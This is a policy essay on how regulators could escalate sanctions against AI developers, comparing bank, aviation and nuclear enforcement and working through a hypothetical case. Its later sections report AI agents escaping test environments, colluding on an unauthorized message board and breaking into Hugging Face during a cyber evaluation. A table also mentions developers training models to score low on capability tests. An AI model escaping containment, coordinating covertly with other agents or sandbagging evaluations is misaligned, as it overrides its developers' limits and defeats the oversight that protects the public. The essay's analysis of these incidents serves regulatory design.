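Critics disagree about whether the cap lasted too long or not long enough. The day after the Fed announced its end, House Financial Services Committee Democrats urged the Fed to reverse an "embarrassing and unwarranted decision". In an earlier letter to the Fed, Senator Elizabeth Warren had pointed to newer problems, including a September 2024 enforcement action by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The bank was then still working through eight consent orders. But the 2018 order had provided for an outside review within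 eight months, and the cap lasted 88 months. Most of that delay was the bank's fault, but some was the Fed's, because it had set itself no deadline and took another eight months to decide after it received the review.

### Boeing's monthly limit

The FAA's cap on Boeing followed the 737 MAX blowout of January 2024. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel that later blew out, called a door plug, for rivet repairs, and that someone had put it back without its four bolts. On 24 January the FAA announced that it would not allow Boeing to expand 737 MAX production until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. In practice this limited production to 38 aircraft a month, when Boeing had been planning to reach 50.

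In February the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan. The plan included six measures for the agency and the company to track, such as workforce skill, parts shortages, rework hours per aircraft and the number of jobs still unfinished when an aircraft moved down the production line. The last measure relates closely to the cause of the accident, because work done out of order is easy to lose track of.

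For more than a year the cap made little difference to output. Boeing had slowed its factory to deal with defects, and at times in the spring of 2024 it built fewer than ten aircraft a month. A strike then stopped the line for seven weeks that autumn. The cap began to limit production only when it reached 38 a month, around May 2025. In October 2025 the FAA agreed to 42 a month after its inspectors reviewed the production lines. Boeing planned to go to 47 next, and to leave at least six months between increases.

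This history makes it hard to credit the cap with Boeing's improvement, but the cap did let the FAA influence how fast the company recovered. The FAA's proposed fine for violations around the time of the accident was $3.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one aircraft.

Boeing's production cap is a better model for AI than Wells Fargo's asset cap in two respects. The FAA judged Boeing by the planes it built, while the Fed spent the first three years of its cap judging documents. The FAA also raised the limit in small steps, so it could check production at 42 planes a month before considering 47, while the Fed lifted Wells Fargo's freeze on growth all at once.

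### What to freeze at an AI developer

A regulator could freeze a developer's total training compute, the size of its largest training run, the measured capability of its models, or its number of users.

| What the regulator freezes | Can the regulator measure it? | How the developer could evade the cap | Could the activity move abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Fairly well, from chip counts, cloud bills and electricity use | Label training as customer service, or get more out of each chip | Yes, to rented data centers, unless the cap covers compute used anywhere |
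| Size of the largest run | Yes, if the developer must give notice and keep logs | Split a run into stages, or keep training an old model | Yes, and one hidden run is harder to find than a whole program |
| Measured capability | Only roughly, and only after training | Test the model without its best tools, or train it to score low | It matters little, if the regulator can test the model itself |
| Number of users | Easily, from accounts and billing records | Let existing customers resell access | Foreign sales can grow unless the cap counts them |

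Total training compute is the closest equivalent of a bank's assets. The Fed counted the assets of all of Wells Fargo's subsidiaries, and an AI regulator should likewise count every chip that the developer, its affiliates or its contractors use for training, in any country. Separating training from other work is harder because the same chips can train a model at night and serve customers in the morning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, adds to the difficulty because most of the computing goes into producing answers, as it does when serving customers. The regulator would need logs of what ran on the chips as well as a count of them.

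A developer whose compute is frozen would also do what Wells Fargo did and give up its least valuable work first. It might cancel minor experiments and keep every chip on its flagship model. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer at the end of a one-year freeze could train a model as good as one that would have needed three times the compute when the freeze began. So a compute freeze would slow the growth of a developer's capabilities but not stop it.

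A limit on the largest run is simpler to check if the regulator adds up all the compute used to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California's law already uses this total to determine which models it covers. Without such a rule, a developer could stop a run just below the limit and start another from the same weights.

A cap on capability would target what the public worries about, but a regulator learns a model's score only after the developer has built the model. A cap also rewards low scores, which discourages the developer from looking hard for dangerous abilities. Capability tests are more useful for deciding when to lift a freeze, since the regulator can have outsiders run them.

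A freeze on new users would get a board's attention because it would hurt revenue immediately. It suits a company that has more users than its staff can monitor. It would do nothing about a dangerous model in training, and the customers turned away would sign up elsewhere.

Because the hypothetical developer skipped its safety tests, I would favor limiting its training runs to the size of the largest model that has passed the tests.

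The developer could then raise the limit by meeting the original requirement. If it still refused, the next step would be a cap on total training compute.

### How far behind a freeze leaves a company

Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. If rivals' compute grows fivefold a year while one company's stays fixed, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 5^t over t years.

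| Length of the freeze | Rivals' training compute relative to the frozen company's |
|---|---|
| 45 days | 1.2 times |
| Three months | 1.5 times |
| Six months | 2.2 times |
| One year | 5 times |
| Two years | 25 times |
| 88 months, as at Wells Fargo | About 130,000 times |

The last row shows why an AI regulator cannot copy the Fed's timetable, although nobody expects growth at that pace to last so long. Three rejected plans and a slow review could leave a developer permanently unable to compete. A freeze of a few months is already a heavy penalty, and a regulator that takes eight months to review a report would more than double it.

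A company that resumes growing fivefold a year after a six-month freeze stays 2.2 times behind. To catch up within a year, it would have to grow about elevenfold. If the company may keep buying chips during the freeze, it can use the new chips when the freeze ends and will have lost mainly time. If the order also stops purchases, the company loses its place in the queue for chips and power, which can take years to recover. A regulator that wants the developer to survive should freeze the use of chips but allow purchases.

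Raising the cap in small steps, as was done with Boeing, would also work for AI developers. The regulator could let the developer's largest training run grow by half after each quarter in which outside tests and inspections went well. Four such increases would allow about fivefold growth in a year, so a developer that met the conditions every quarter would keep pace with its rivals but not make up the growth it had lost.

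The financial cost of a cap would come late, as it did at Wells Fargo. Training is a huge expense, so a developer forbidden to train larger models might report better profits for the first few months while customers kept paying for its existing ones. Its executives would feel the penalty before it showed in the accounts, because their best researchers could leave for a company that was still training larger models.

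### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The developers' own pauses after the summer's break-ins are some evidence that a company can stop one part of its training without closing down. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Less than a week after that run restarted, it began rolling out its flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

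Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings, such as computer networks, in which a model practices tasks. OpenAI's pause was broader. After an agent got around a network filter on 20 September, the company decided to pause other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Inference with tool-use covers any work in which a model operates software as well as producing text.

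A regulator could therefore limit an order to a type of training, a single run, a set of environments or a permission such as internet access. The companies' engineers were able to identify and switch off each of these within days. If a developer's agents escape during cyber exercises, stopping those exercises would be far more proportionate than freezing all its compute.

The pauses are weaker evidence about enforcement. The companies chose what to stop and when to restart, they had an incentive to pause the work they could best spare, and no regulator checked the logs. A company that pauses one kind of training can also move the chips to another, so an order would have to specify whether the company's total compute may still grow. A regulator can also learn little from a two-week pause announced after the fact about how the same company would behave in the fifth month of a freeze it had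 opposed.

### Objections to a cap

A cap on one company helps its competitors. When the Fed capped Wells Fargo's assets, reporters named JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citigroup as likely to benefit. The United States has thousands of banks, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so holding one back for a year could leave its customers with fewer choices and higher prices long after the cap ended. This is a good reason to keep caps short and to let the developer continue selling models that have passed their tests.

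A cap may also move business toward less careful companies. A developer that investigates and reports its own incidents gives the regulator evidence for a cap, while a competitor that keeps no logs appears to have had none. If the regulator capped companies for having incidents, companies would soon stop looking for them. The trigger should be a failure to fix a known fault by a deadline, which is what led to Wells Fargo's cap. The regulator would also have to inspect the competitors that gained from the cap, starting with those that had reported nothing.

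Freezing every developer at once would be a policy for the whole field rather than a sanction, since it would punish companies that had broken no rule. It would, however, avoid favoring any developer, and Dario Amodei's September essay called for the industry to coordinate its pace.

Officials who worry about China object that a freeze gives the lead to a foreign rival. If Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, a six-month freeze on the leading American company could use up most of its lead. This is a strong argument against a national pause but a much weaker one against a cap on one company, because the other American developers would keep training. If the capped company guards its weights badly, a freeze also protects the lead, because a foreign government might steal any larger model the company trained before fixing its security.

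The argument is strongest when a single company is well ahead of the rest and the military depends on it. Even then, the regulator could avoid wasting computing power by letting the frozen developer rent its idle chips to competitors whose safety tests were up to date.

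## Choosing the first sanction, escalating and relaxing

A regulator that has every sanction described so far must still decide which to use first, when to go further and when to stop. Nuclear and bank supervisors have written procedures for this, and an AI regulator could borrow from both. The procedure would have five steps:

1. Grade the breach by the harm it did or could have done, the company's intent, its record and its candor.
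2. Choose a starting sanction that matches the grade.
3. Set a deadline and a test that an outsider can check.
4. Tell the company in advance what will happen if it fails.
5. Relax the sanction when the company passes the test.

### Grading the breach

Under the NRC's enforcement policy, staff ask whether a violation did harm or plausibly could have, whether it hindered the agency's oversight, and whether it was willful, which includes careless disregard for a rule. Staff then assign one of four severity levels, from level I for violations that had, or could have had, serious safety consequences to level IV for those that posed almost no danger. Level IV violations generally don't bring a formal citation, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

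The company's record and candor matter most when the NRC sets the fine. Staff check whether the company had another serious violation in the past two years or since the last two inspections, whichever is longer, whether it found the problem itself, and whether it fixed the problem quickly and thoroughly. The NRC then normally imposes no fine, the standard fine or double the standard fine. A company that found and fixed its own violation usually pays nothing, while a repeat offender that did neither pays double. A company that corrects a false statement before the NRC relies on it or asks about it can usually expect no penalty.

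An AI regulator could copy this method but not the amounts. The NRC's maximum fine is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026), and the hypothetical developer earns that in about ten minutes. Letting an honest company off entirely would also be a mistake if the breach was profitable. The developer gained $300 million by launching early, so the regulator should always take the gain away and let candor and repairs decide how much to add. A schedule for AI might look like this:

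| Grade | Example | Starting sanction |
|---|---|---|
| IV | The company runs its tests but files the report a week late. | A recorded finding and 30 days to fix the cause |
| III | It runs fewer tests than the rule requires, notices and tells the regulator. | A correction plan and the loss of any gain |
| II | Its executives knowingly skip the tests, but no harm comes to light. | A fine of up to twice the gain, and a new license condition |
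| I | The untested model helps someone carry out a serious attack, or the company gives the regulator false information. | An immediate restriction on the model, a monitor, and personal sanctions |

The hypothetical developer's breach would be level II. The missing tests measure whether the model can break into computer networks, so the potential harm was large, and the executives knew what they were skipping. The company had a clean record and told the truth when asked, but it did not report the breach on its own.

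*Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) notes that a numerical grade can hide a great deal of doubt, so staff should write down their reasons for it. The paper describes how Canada's banking regulator requires supervisors to record whether a bank's risk is rising or falling, and over what period. An AI regulator could record the same information for a developer that has never broken a rule but has just lost half its safety team.

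### The NRC's response matrix

At nuclear power plants, the NRC mostly responds to poor performance with more inspection, not fines. Inspectors give each problem they find a color for its importance to safety: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. The statistics that plants report on their own performance get colors too. The colors place each reactor in one of five columns of a published table called the Action Matrix. The column names below come from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), and the averages from *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011), a review of the system's first decade by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

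| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does | Average number of reactors, 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee response | Results in the expected range | Normal inspections | 80 |
| Regulatory response | Performance slightly below expectations | Extra inspections | 17 |
| Degraded performance | A further decline, such as a yellow finding | More extra inspections | 4 |
| Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | A red finding, several yellow ones, or a decline that lasts five quarters | Special inspection plan | 2 |
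| Unacceptable performance | Severe and widespread problems | Shutdown | 0 |

The Palo Verde plant in Arizona shows how the matrix can work. When its results began to slip, its owner blamed isolated incidents and statistical flukes. The reactors moved to the next column, and the extra inspections found more incidents of the kind the owner had called isolated. This continued until the owner replaced the plant's senior managers, and the new managers improved its performance. The NRC could send more inspectors without first convincing the owner that its explanations were wrong, but the reactors spent more than four years outside the best column.

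The NRC does not return a reactor to lighter oversight just because its performance indicators improve. If an indicator returns to green before the NRC has finished its extra inspection, the agency keeps a matching finding open until the inspection is done. An AI developer should likewise have to show that it fixed the cause of a failed test, because it can often pass a rerun by training its model on the questions.

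### Discretion or fixed triggers

Under the matrix, crossing a threshold leads the NRC to consider a similar range of actions at every plant, and staff choose within that range. To act outside it, a regional head must ask the agency's top executive, who must inform the commissioners. NRC commissioner Crowell accepts that staff need some discretion but thinks similar violations should ideally bring consistent outcomes (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009*, 2025).

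Discretion lets a regulator consider facts that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but it also lets the regulator put off unpleasant decisions. In the 1980s, American supervisors allowed hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations to stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with "prompt corrective action", which requires bank supervisors to act as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. The main measure compares it with the bank's assets, weighted by risk.

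| Category | Capital ratio in 2008 | What the law required |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% to 10% | No deposits through brokers without a waiver |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | A plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | At least one harsher step, such as selling shares or replacing managers |
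| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Closure or government control within 90 days, unless regulators agreed on something better |

Two other capital ratios could also move a bank down a category.

The law seemed to work at first. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had raised their capital ratios in response without taking offsetting credit risks. It worked much less well in the 2008 crisis. In June 2011 the Government Accountability Office reported that every bank that had gone through the process for lack of capital since 2008, and then failed, had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had never gone through it. These figures understate the law's benefits because they leave out banks that it may have pushed to raise capital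 in time, but they still show that the triggers often came too late to limit losses.

One reason is that capital falls only after a bank records its losses. Supervisors had often seen risky lending long before then, but the law did not require them to act. Washington Mutual, the largest bank ever to fail in the United States, still counted as well capitalized when regulators closed it in September 2008.

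Officials also bent the rule. In May 2008 a senior regional official at the Office of Thrift Supervision let the mortgage lender IndyMac count $18 million from its parent company as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top category, so it did not need a waiver to take deposits through brokers. IndyMac failed two months later, costing the insurance fund more than $10 billion.

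For AI, the number of people harmed would be as late a signal as capital was for banks. A missing test report is a much better trigger because it comes before the harm and is hard to dispute. An AI law could require the regulator to act within ten working days when:

- a developer releases a model without the required test report;
- an incident report is more than five days late;
- a developer refuses an approved tester access;
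- a developer misses a deadline in an earlier order.

The regulator would still judge how dangerous a model is, how large a fine should be and whether a repair is good enough. It could depart from a fixed response only if its head signed a written explanation, which the regulator would publish within a month. This would make secret favors harder to arrange, though a dishonest official could still backdate a document.

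### The whole sequence

The table below shows how the procedure would apply to the hypothetical developer in 2028 under the invented licensing law. The company released its model on 7 February. As in the earlier example, the model earns $10 million a day more profit than the one it replaced. By assumption, half of that extra profit comes from users who would lose access under a restriction. The costs of lawyers and tests are guesses.

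| Date | What happens | Cost of this step | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | A former employee reports that the company skipped the cyberattack tests. | None | None |
| 8 March | The regulator demands test logs and launch messages by 22 March. They confirm the report. | $2 million | $2 million |
| 27 March | The regulator proposes a level II grade and gives the company ten working days to respond. | Included above | $2 million |
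| 2 May | The regulator fines the company twice its gain, because it did not come forward and kept selling the untested model. | $600 million | $602 million |
| 2 May | A new license condition requires the company to give an approved tester the model by 19 May and deliver the tester's report by 23 June. If it fails, only verified business customers may use the model from 26 June. | $5 million | $607 million |
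| 23 June | The company misses the deadline, having given the tester access only on 14 June. | None yet | $607 million |
| 26 June | The restriction starts. | $5 million a day, or $315 million by 28 August | $922 million |
| 24 July | The regulator finds that unverified customers still reach the model through a reseller, although the company certified on 10 July that none could. The company accepts a monitor. | $24 million over two years | $946 million |
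| 28 August, if the company recovers | The tester has reported that new safeguards block its attacks. The regulator lifts the restriction. | None | $946 million |
| 28 August, if it does not | The company has withheld the version of the model without filters, so the tester cannot finish. The regulator suspends the model. | $10 million a day, or $630 million by 30 October | About $1.56 billion by 30 October |
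| 30 October | The regulator applies for revocation. | Perhaps $10 billion if it succeeds | About $11.6 billion |

The last two rows count the monitor's pay only up to 30 October.

If the company had met the June deadline, the total cost would have been $607 million. Missing the deadline cost another $339 million, which is more than the company gained by skipping the tests.

The order of 2 May set a date, a test that anyone could check and a consequence. The regulator did not need to make a new decision in June, so the company had little chance to negotiate another month. The consequence also fitted the breach, because fewer people could use the model until someone had tested it. If the early evidence had suggested that the model could cause a disaster, the regulator should have started with the restriction. The next section discusses this problem.

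In the recovery case, the regulator lifts the restriction within ten working days of the tester's report. The monitor and the testing condition stay until the company has gone two years and three releases without a serious breach. The NRC can similarly continue extra oversight for up to two years after a reactor leaves the fourth column. Baldwin and Black warn that goodwill is hard to rebuild after punishment. A published test helps because a restriction can end before the company regains the regulator's trust.

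In the other case, the regulator can give the court messages proving that executives knew about the missing tests. It can also show that a fine did not change their behavior, that the company provided a false certificate, and that it refused to comply for nine weeks during a suspension. The company would struggle to argue that a milder measure might have worked. The regulator applied for revocation less than eight months after the former employee's report. That is fast by most regulators' standards, but a leading developer could release a new model in that time, so the same condition would need to cover the company's new models.

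### Can companies budget for violations?

Critics say that a published schedule tells a company the price of breaking the law, and the example partly supports them. At the earlier example's 30 percent chance of detection, it would take a penalty of about $1 billion to deter the company, so a board that planned to comply as soon as the regulator acted would risk the $607 million and skip the tests.

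But the fine in this example would be too small even if it were secret. The regulator should therefore publish the minimum response to each grade of breach and keep the power to impose a much heavier sanction when a breach was hard to detect.

The later steps are harder to budget for, because a restriction costs money every day until the company passes the tests, and executives cannot be sure when that will be. A clear schedule also helps honest employees. An engineer who wants to delay a launch can show her boss exactly what will happen if the company skips the tests. Keeping the schedule secret would mainly benefit companies rich enough to hire the regulator's former officials.

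### How sequences fail

Repeated warnings are the easiest enforcement failure to spot. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its action matrix in 2000, it kept a watch list of problem plants, and the Dresden plant in Illinois was on it for eight of the list's last ten years. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that the matrix had not solved the problem, since 20 reactors spent at least 40 percent of its first decade outside the column for the best performers. An AI regulator should publish how often it has answered a second breach with the same sanction as the first.

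Negotiated deadlines do similar damage less visibly. The Federal Reserve gave Wells Fargo two extensions for its plans in 2018, then rejected the plans again. If a regulator moves most of its deadlines, companies will plan around the later dates. Some extensions are fair, for example when an approved tester falls ill, but the regulator should have to publish each one with the reason.

When a regulator is short of skilled staff, a badly run company can look well run. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC later judged that no other incident since Three Mile Island in 1979 had brought an American reactor closer to a meltdown. Yet a month after the discovery, the NRC's yearly review ranked the plant among the best in the country. Inspectors had spent little time there because they thought it was well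 run and because another plant in the region needed them. They therefore found few problems, which seemed to confirm their view.

NRC insiders also told UCS that managers had downgraded findings when they lacked inspectors for the follow-up. UCS thought the numbers supported this, since each of the four NRC regions averaged five or six reactors outside the best column. These accounts are anecdotal, though, and the similar numbers might only mean that plants performed similarly across regions. A better check is whether serious findings drop when inspectors leave.

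The plants' own statistics would not reveal the problem, because they were green more than 99 percent of the time. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with others, cut its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency attributes the cut to the industry's better performance, but shorter inspections also find fewer problems. An AI regulator with a small budget should inspect every developer at least once per major release, including those with clean records.

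Politics can decide when a regulator acts. Sparrow (2020), in *Fundamentals of Regulatory Design*, writes that the public blames regulators right after a disaster and complains about red tape in quiet periods. A regulator that follows this mood will punish one developer harshly in the week of a scandal and ignore the same breach a year later. A president or governor may also want a rival's supporters punished or a friendly company spared. Signs of political influence include sanctions clustered around elections and similar breaches punished after two months at one company and two years at another. If the regulator publishes the dates when it learned of each breach and when it acted, others can make these comparisons.

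Some developers may become too valuable to punish. In 2013 Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, told senators that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, though he later insisted that no bank was too big to charge. Regulators could face the same difficulty with an AI company if hospitals, the army and the state budget all depended on it. Warning signs include fines that shrink as a share of revenue while companies grow, and officials who cite a company's customers as a reason to wait. The regulator can reduce this dependence in advance by requiring each developer to keep an older, tested model ready to take over. Hospitals could then stay open, with some inconvenience, if the regulator suspended the new model.

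## When a single violation could be catastrophic

In the sequence above, the untested model stayed on public sale for 140 days before the regulator restricted it, and the example assumed that no disaster happened in that time. A regulator that escalates learns about a company from its violations. This suits a nursing home that has put off a repair, because the inspector can come back next month, but not a developer whose first serious violation could cause harm that no later sanction could undo. Such a violation could help someone release a pathogen, or let a model escape to computers nobody can switch off.

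Ayres and Braithwaite defend graduated sanctions partly by quoting the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that graduated deterrence can still work after an attack has begun. An attacker who meets unexpected resistance may change his mind, as long as the attack takes time. Attacks by AI agents may not take long enough, since agents can break into a company's network over a weekend.

Harrington's result strengthens the objection, because it involves tolerating violations by companies under light supervision. With a 10 percent chance of inspection per period, as in the earlier example, a company that violates the rules every period commits ten violations on average by the time an inspector catches it. If each violation has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of a disaster by then is about 1 percent.

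A fine after a disaster cannot deter a developer from risking a loss larger than the company's value. Suppose a developer is worth $400 billion and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, but the owners cannot lose more than their company, so their expected loss is only $400 million. They would not spend $600 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, although society would gain from it. The fine would not change their decision, because the disaster would already have cost them the whole company. Fining them beforehand for lacking the safeguard can still work.

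### What the theorists say about starting high

Baldwin and Black think a regulator that controls potentially catastrophic risks may have to go straight to its severe sanctions. They add that high risk can justify starting with tougher measures even when it isn't catastrophic, at least if the regulator can assess companies cheaply. In a footnote, they cite a 2004 article by Murphy on the Australian Tax Office, which discusses the opposite view that regulators should try persuasion first where possible, because people who feel fairly treated comply more willingly. But the tax office can usually recover an unpaid bill later, so starting with persuasion is much less risky there than where a single violation could be catastrophic.

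Ayres and Braithwaite leave some room for severity, noting that the state can afford automatic punishment only for the most serious offenses. If an offense is so lucrative that no penalty could deter it, they would have the regulator stop trying to deter the company and take away its ability to offend, ultimately by withdrawing its license. But they present this as the last stage, after the regulator has appealed to the company's sense of responsibility and then tried deterrent threats.

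Braithwaite later applied the preference for persuasion to a nuclear plant operator that flouts its safety duties and puts thousands of lives at risk (*Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, 2005). Even then, he says, the regulator should normally start with dialogue. However serious the breach, the regulator should depart from this only for "compelling reasons", which he does not define there. He argues that coercion looks more legitimate once dialogue has failed, and that people obey regulators they consider fair.

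He is stricter about incompetence. He writes that a company must lose its license if its whole management system is incapable of running a nuclear plant. This case may fit frontier AI better than the defiant operator does, since a developer can lose control of its agents without intending to break any rule.

In a later work, *Simple Solutions to Complex Catastrophes* (2024), Braithwaite discusses climate change, war, epidemics and financial crises. He again wants regulators to try the less intrusive measures first and add others until something works, but he puts much more weight on detecting trouble early and responding fast. He also wants governments to close coal-fired power stations and ban cars with combustion engines, though these are policies for whole industries rather than penalties for a breach. He doubts that severe punishment is the main thing that prevents violations in any field,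 since the agencies that punish hardest do not have the lowest rates of lawbreaking.

### A rule for choosing the first sanction

None of these arguments gives a regulator a threshold for starting high. One way to set it is to compare the danger of waiting with the cost of acting. The regulator should start with the stronger sanction if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that a further violation causes a disaster, L is the cost of the disaster, and C is the cost of the stronger sanction, including what customers lose.

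Suppose the regulator considers taking the hypothetical developer's untested model off the market for three weeks while an outsider tests it. The company would lose $10 million a day in extra profit, or $210 million. If its customers lose about as much, the cost of the restriction, C, is roughly $400 million. If selling the model untested carries a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss, p × L, is $1 billion. Because this is more than C, the regulator should restrict the model at once and settle the fine later.

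| Chance of a $1 trillion disaster | Expected loss | Better first step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | Fine and license condition |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Fine and license condition |
| 1 in 2,500 | $400 million | Either |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Three-week restriction |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | Three-week restriction, or a longer one |

Nobody knows which row describes a real model, and averaging the guesses can mislead. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the true figure is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,000, which favors the restriction, even though the official believes the danger is probably tiny. Anyone who persuaded officials to give an alarming estimate a little weight could justify restricting every model this way. So the regulator needs some reason to think that this model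 is more dangerous than the rest.

The restriction also has to reduce the danger enough to justify its cost. If it would remove only 30 percent of the danger, perhaps because someone has already stolen a copy of the weights, it would save $300 million in expected losses and cost $400 million. However, the regulator can lift a restriction after three weeks if the tests find nothing, while nobody can reverse the disaster. That is a good reason to act when the probability of disaster is somewhat below the break-even point, but it can't justify restricting a model when the probability is 1 in 100,000.

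The FRONTIER Act would require a similar comparison. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, outside assessors would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To do so, they would need at least an implicit view of p.

### Escalating on warning signs

Defenders of graduated sanctions can reply that the regulator should escalate in response to warning signs instead of waiting for a disaster. A developer that skips a test, guards its weights badly or hides an incident may not have harmed anyone yet, but the regulator can already fine it, then restrict its models, and finally revoke its license. Fines can also deter at this stage, because the company is still solvent.

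The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assigns colors to safety findings at nuclear plants. Where its staff can calculate the risk, the color reflects how much a fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. White starts at an increase of one in a million, yellow at one in 100,000 and red at one in 10,000. A single red finding moves a plant into the heaviest oversight short of a shutdown, even if the fault hurt no one.

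An accident elsewhere can also serve as a warning. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, an NRC task force saw no imminent risk at American plants but recommended improvements. The agency then issued orders that changed existing plant licenses, as *Nuclear Power, Risk, and Retroactivity* describes, and the plants did not have to break a rule first.

Aviation regulators also ground aircraft on warning signs, but they have sometimes acted too mildly. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots of an emergency procedure while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the planes keep flying, and in March 2019 another one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The estimate covered decades, so the danger in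 any one month probably looked small.

A warning sign also gives a regulator evidence about the unknown p. Suppose officials initially estimate a 1-in-10,000 chance that a model could cause a disaster. The model then escapes its test environment, which experts think is 20 times more likely for a dangerous model than for a harmless one. The chance rises to about 1 in 500 and the expected loss to $2 billion, five times the cost of the restriction. The factor of 20 is a guess, but experts can debate it using evidence from other models.

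The NRC has a better basis for its numbers than an AI regulator would. A reactor has a known set of pumps, valves and backup generators, so engineers can work out what else would have to fail before the core melted. No one has a comparable account of the steps between an agent leaving its test environment and a catastrophe, so an AI regulator could rank warning signs only roughly.

Inspectors in many industries have told Braithwaite that the best predictor of a future catastrophe may be general sloppiness, much of it in minor matters and near misses that nobody records, so he favors inspectors who are stationed on site. After a series of mine disasters, American regulators placed resident inspectors in the 78 mines with the worst accident rates, and those mines then had fewer accidents than average. Mines picked for a terrible record tend to improve anyway, but chance alone would only bring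 them back toward the average.

Some disasters would give no warning. A thief who copies a model's weights may leave no trace, and a terrorist may need only one useful answer from a model that passed its tests. Published weights can't be recalled, even if the developer has a spotless record. In these cases, escalating sanctions come too late whatever triggers them, so the regulator has to check the safeguards before it allows the developer to proceed.

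### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack is a fair test of escalating sanctions in response to warning signs. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

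| Date | Warning sign | What a regulator could have ordered |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI models escape a test and interact with RubyGems. The company does not file the report that the AI Act requires. | An outside check of the test environment before the next cyber test |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious agent activity to the cyber test and advise that it can continue. | A pause until an outsider has read the agents' logs |
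| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server. | No restart until the company has explained the crash |
| 7 July | The tests resume. | A block on all connections to outside networks |

No authority had a power suited to these signs. The European Commission could not fine a developer over a general-purpose model until 2 August, and lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model in testing. California's attorney general could sue under the state's frontier law for a broken promise or an unreported incident, but could not use it to stop a test. He could also have asked a court for an order under general consumer law, which he did in November, four months after the attack. The Commerce Department had halted Anthropic's models in June by restricting foreigners' access to them, but that would have been a strange way to stop an internal test.

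Officials would also have needed to know about the signs of June and July, which were in OpenAI's internal records. If the activity of 27 June had counted as a reportable incident in California, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. New York's 72-hour deadline, which is not yet in force, would have fallen on 30 June. The FRONTIER Act would make loss of control a reportable incident, but staff who thought the activity harmless might not have reported it under any of these laws. Even with a report, the secretary of commerce could not easily have found that a crashed server showed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

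Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Consecutive three-week pauses for each of the more than 80 losses of control cited in California's complaint would have stopped testing for more than four years. A workable trigger for a pause would have to be narrower, such as an agent reaching a system outside the developer's network, or behavior that staff cannot explain within a day.

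The incident in May would meet that test, and it left about two months to act. An outside check of how OpenAI isolated its agents would have been a mild sanction, far less burdensome than the restrictions and lawsuits that regulators considered after the attack. The check might have missed the flaw that the agents later exploited. Still, the case supports early, modest sanctions more than severe ones, provided that someone outside the company hears about the first escape.

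### Enforcement time and AI time

Enforcement is slow compared with AI progress. A common measure of that progress is the task horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated that the task horizon doubles in about four months. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, gave a similar figure. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months.

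| Enforcement period | Length | Growth in the task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Longest provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | 45 days | 1.3 times |
| Former employee's report to restriction, in the hypothetical case | 112 days | 1.9 times |
| Hugging Face attack to 4 December, with no formal EU proceedings opened | 146 days | 2.3 times |
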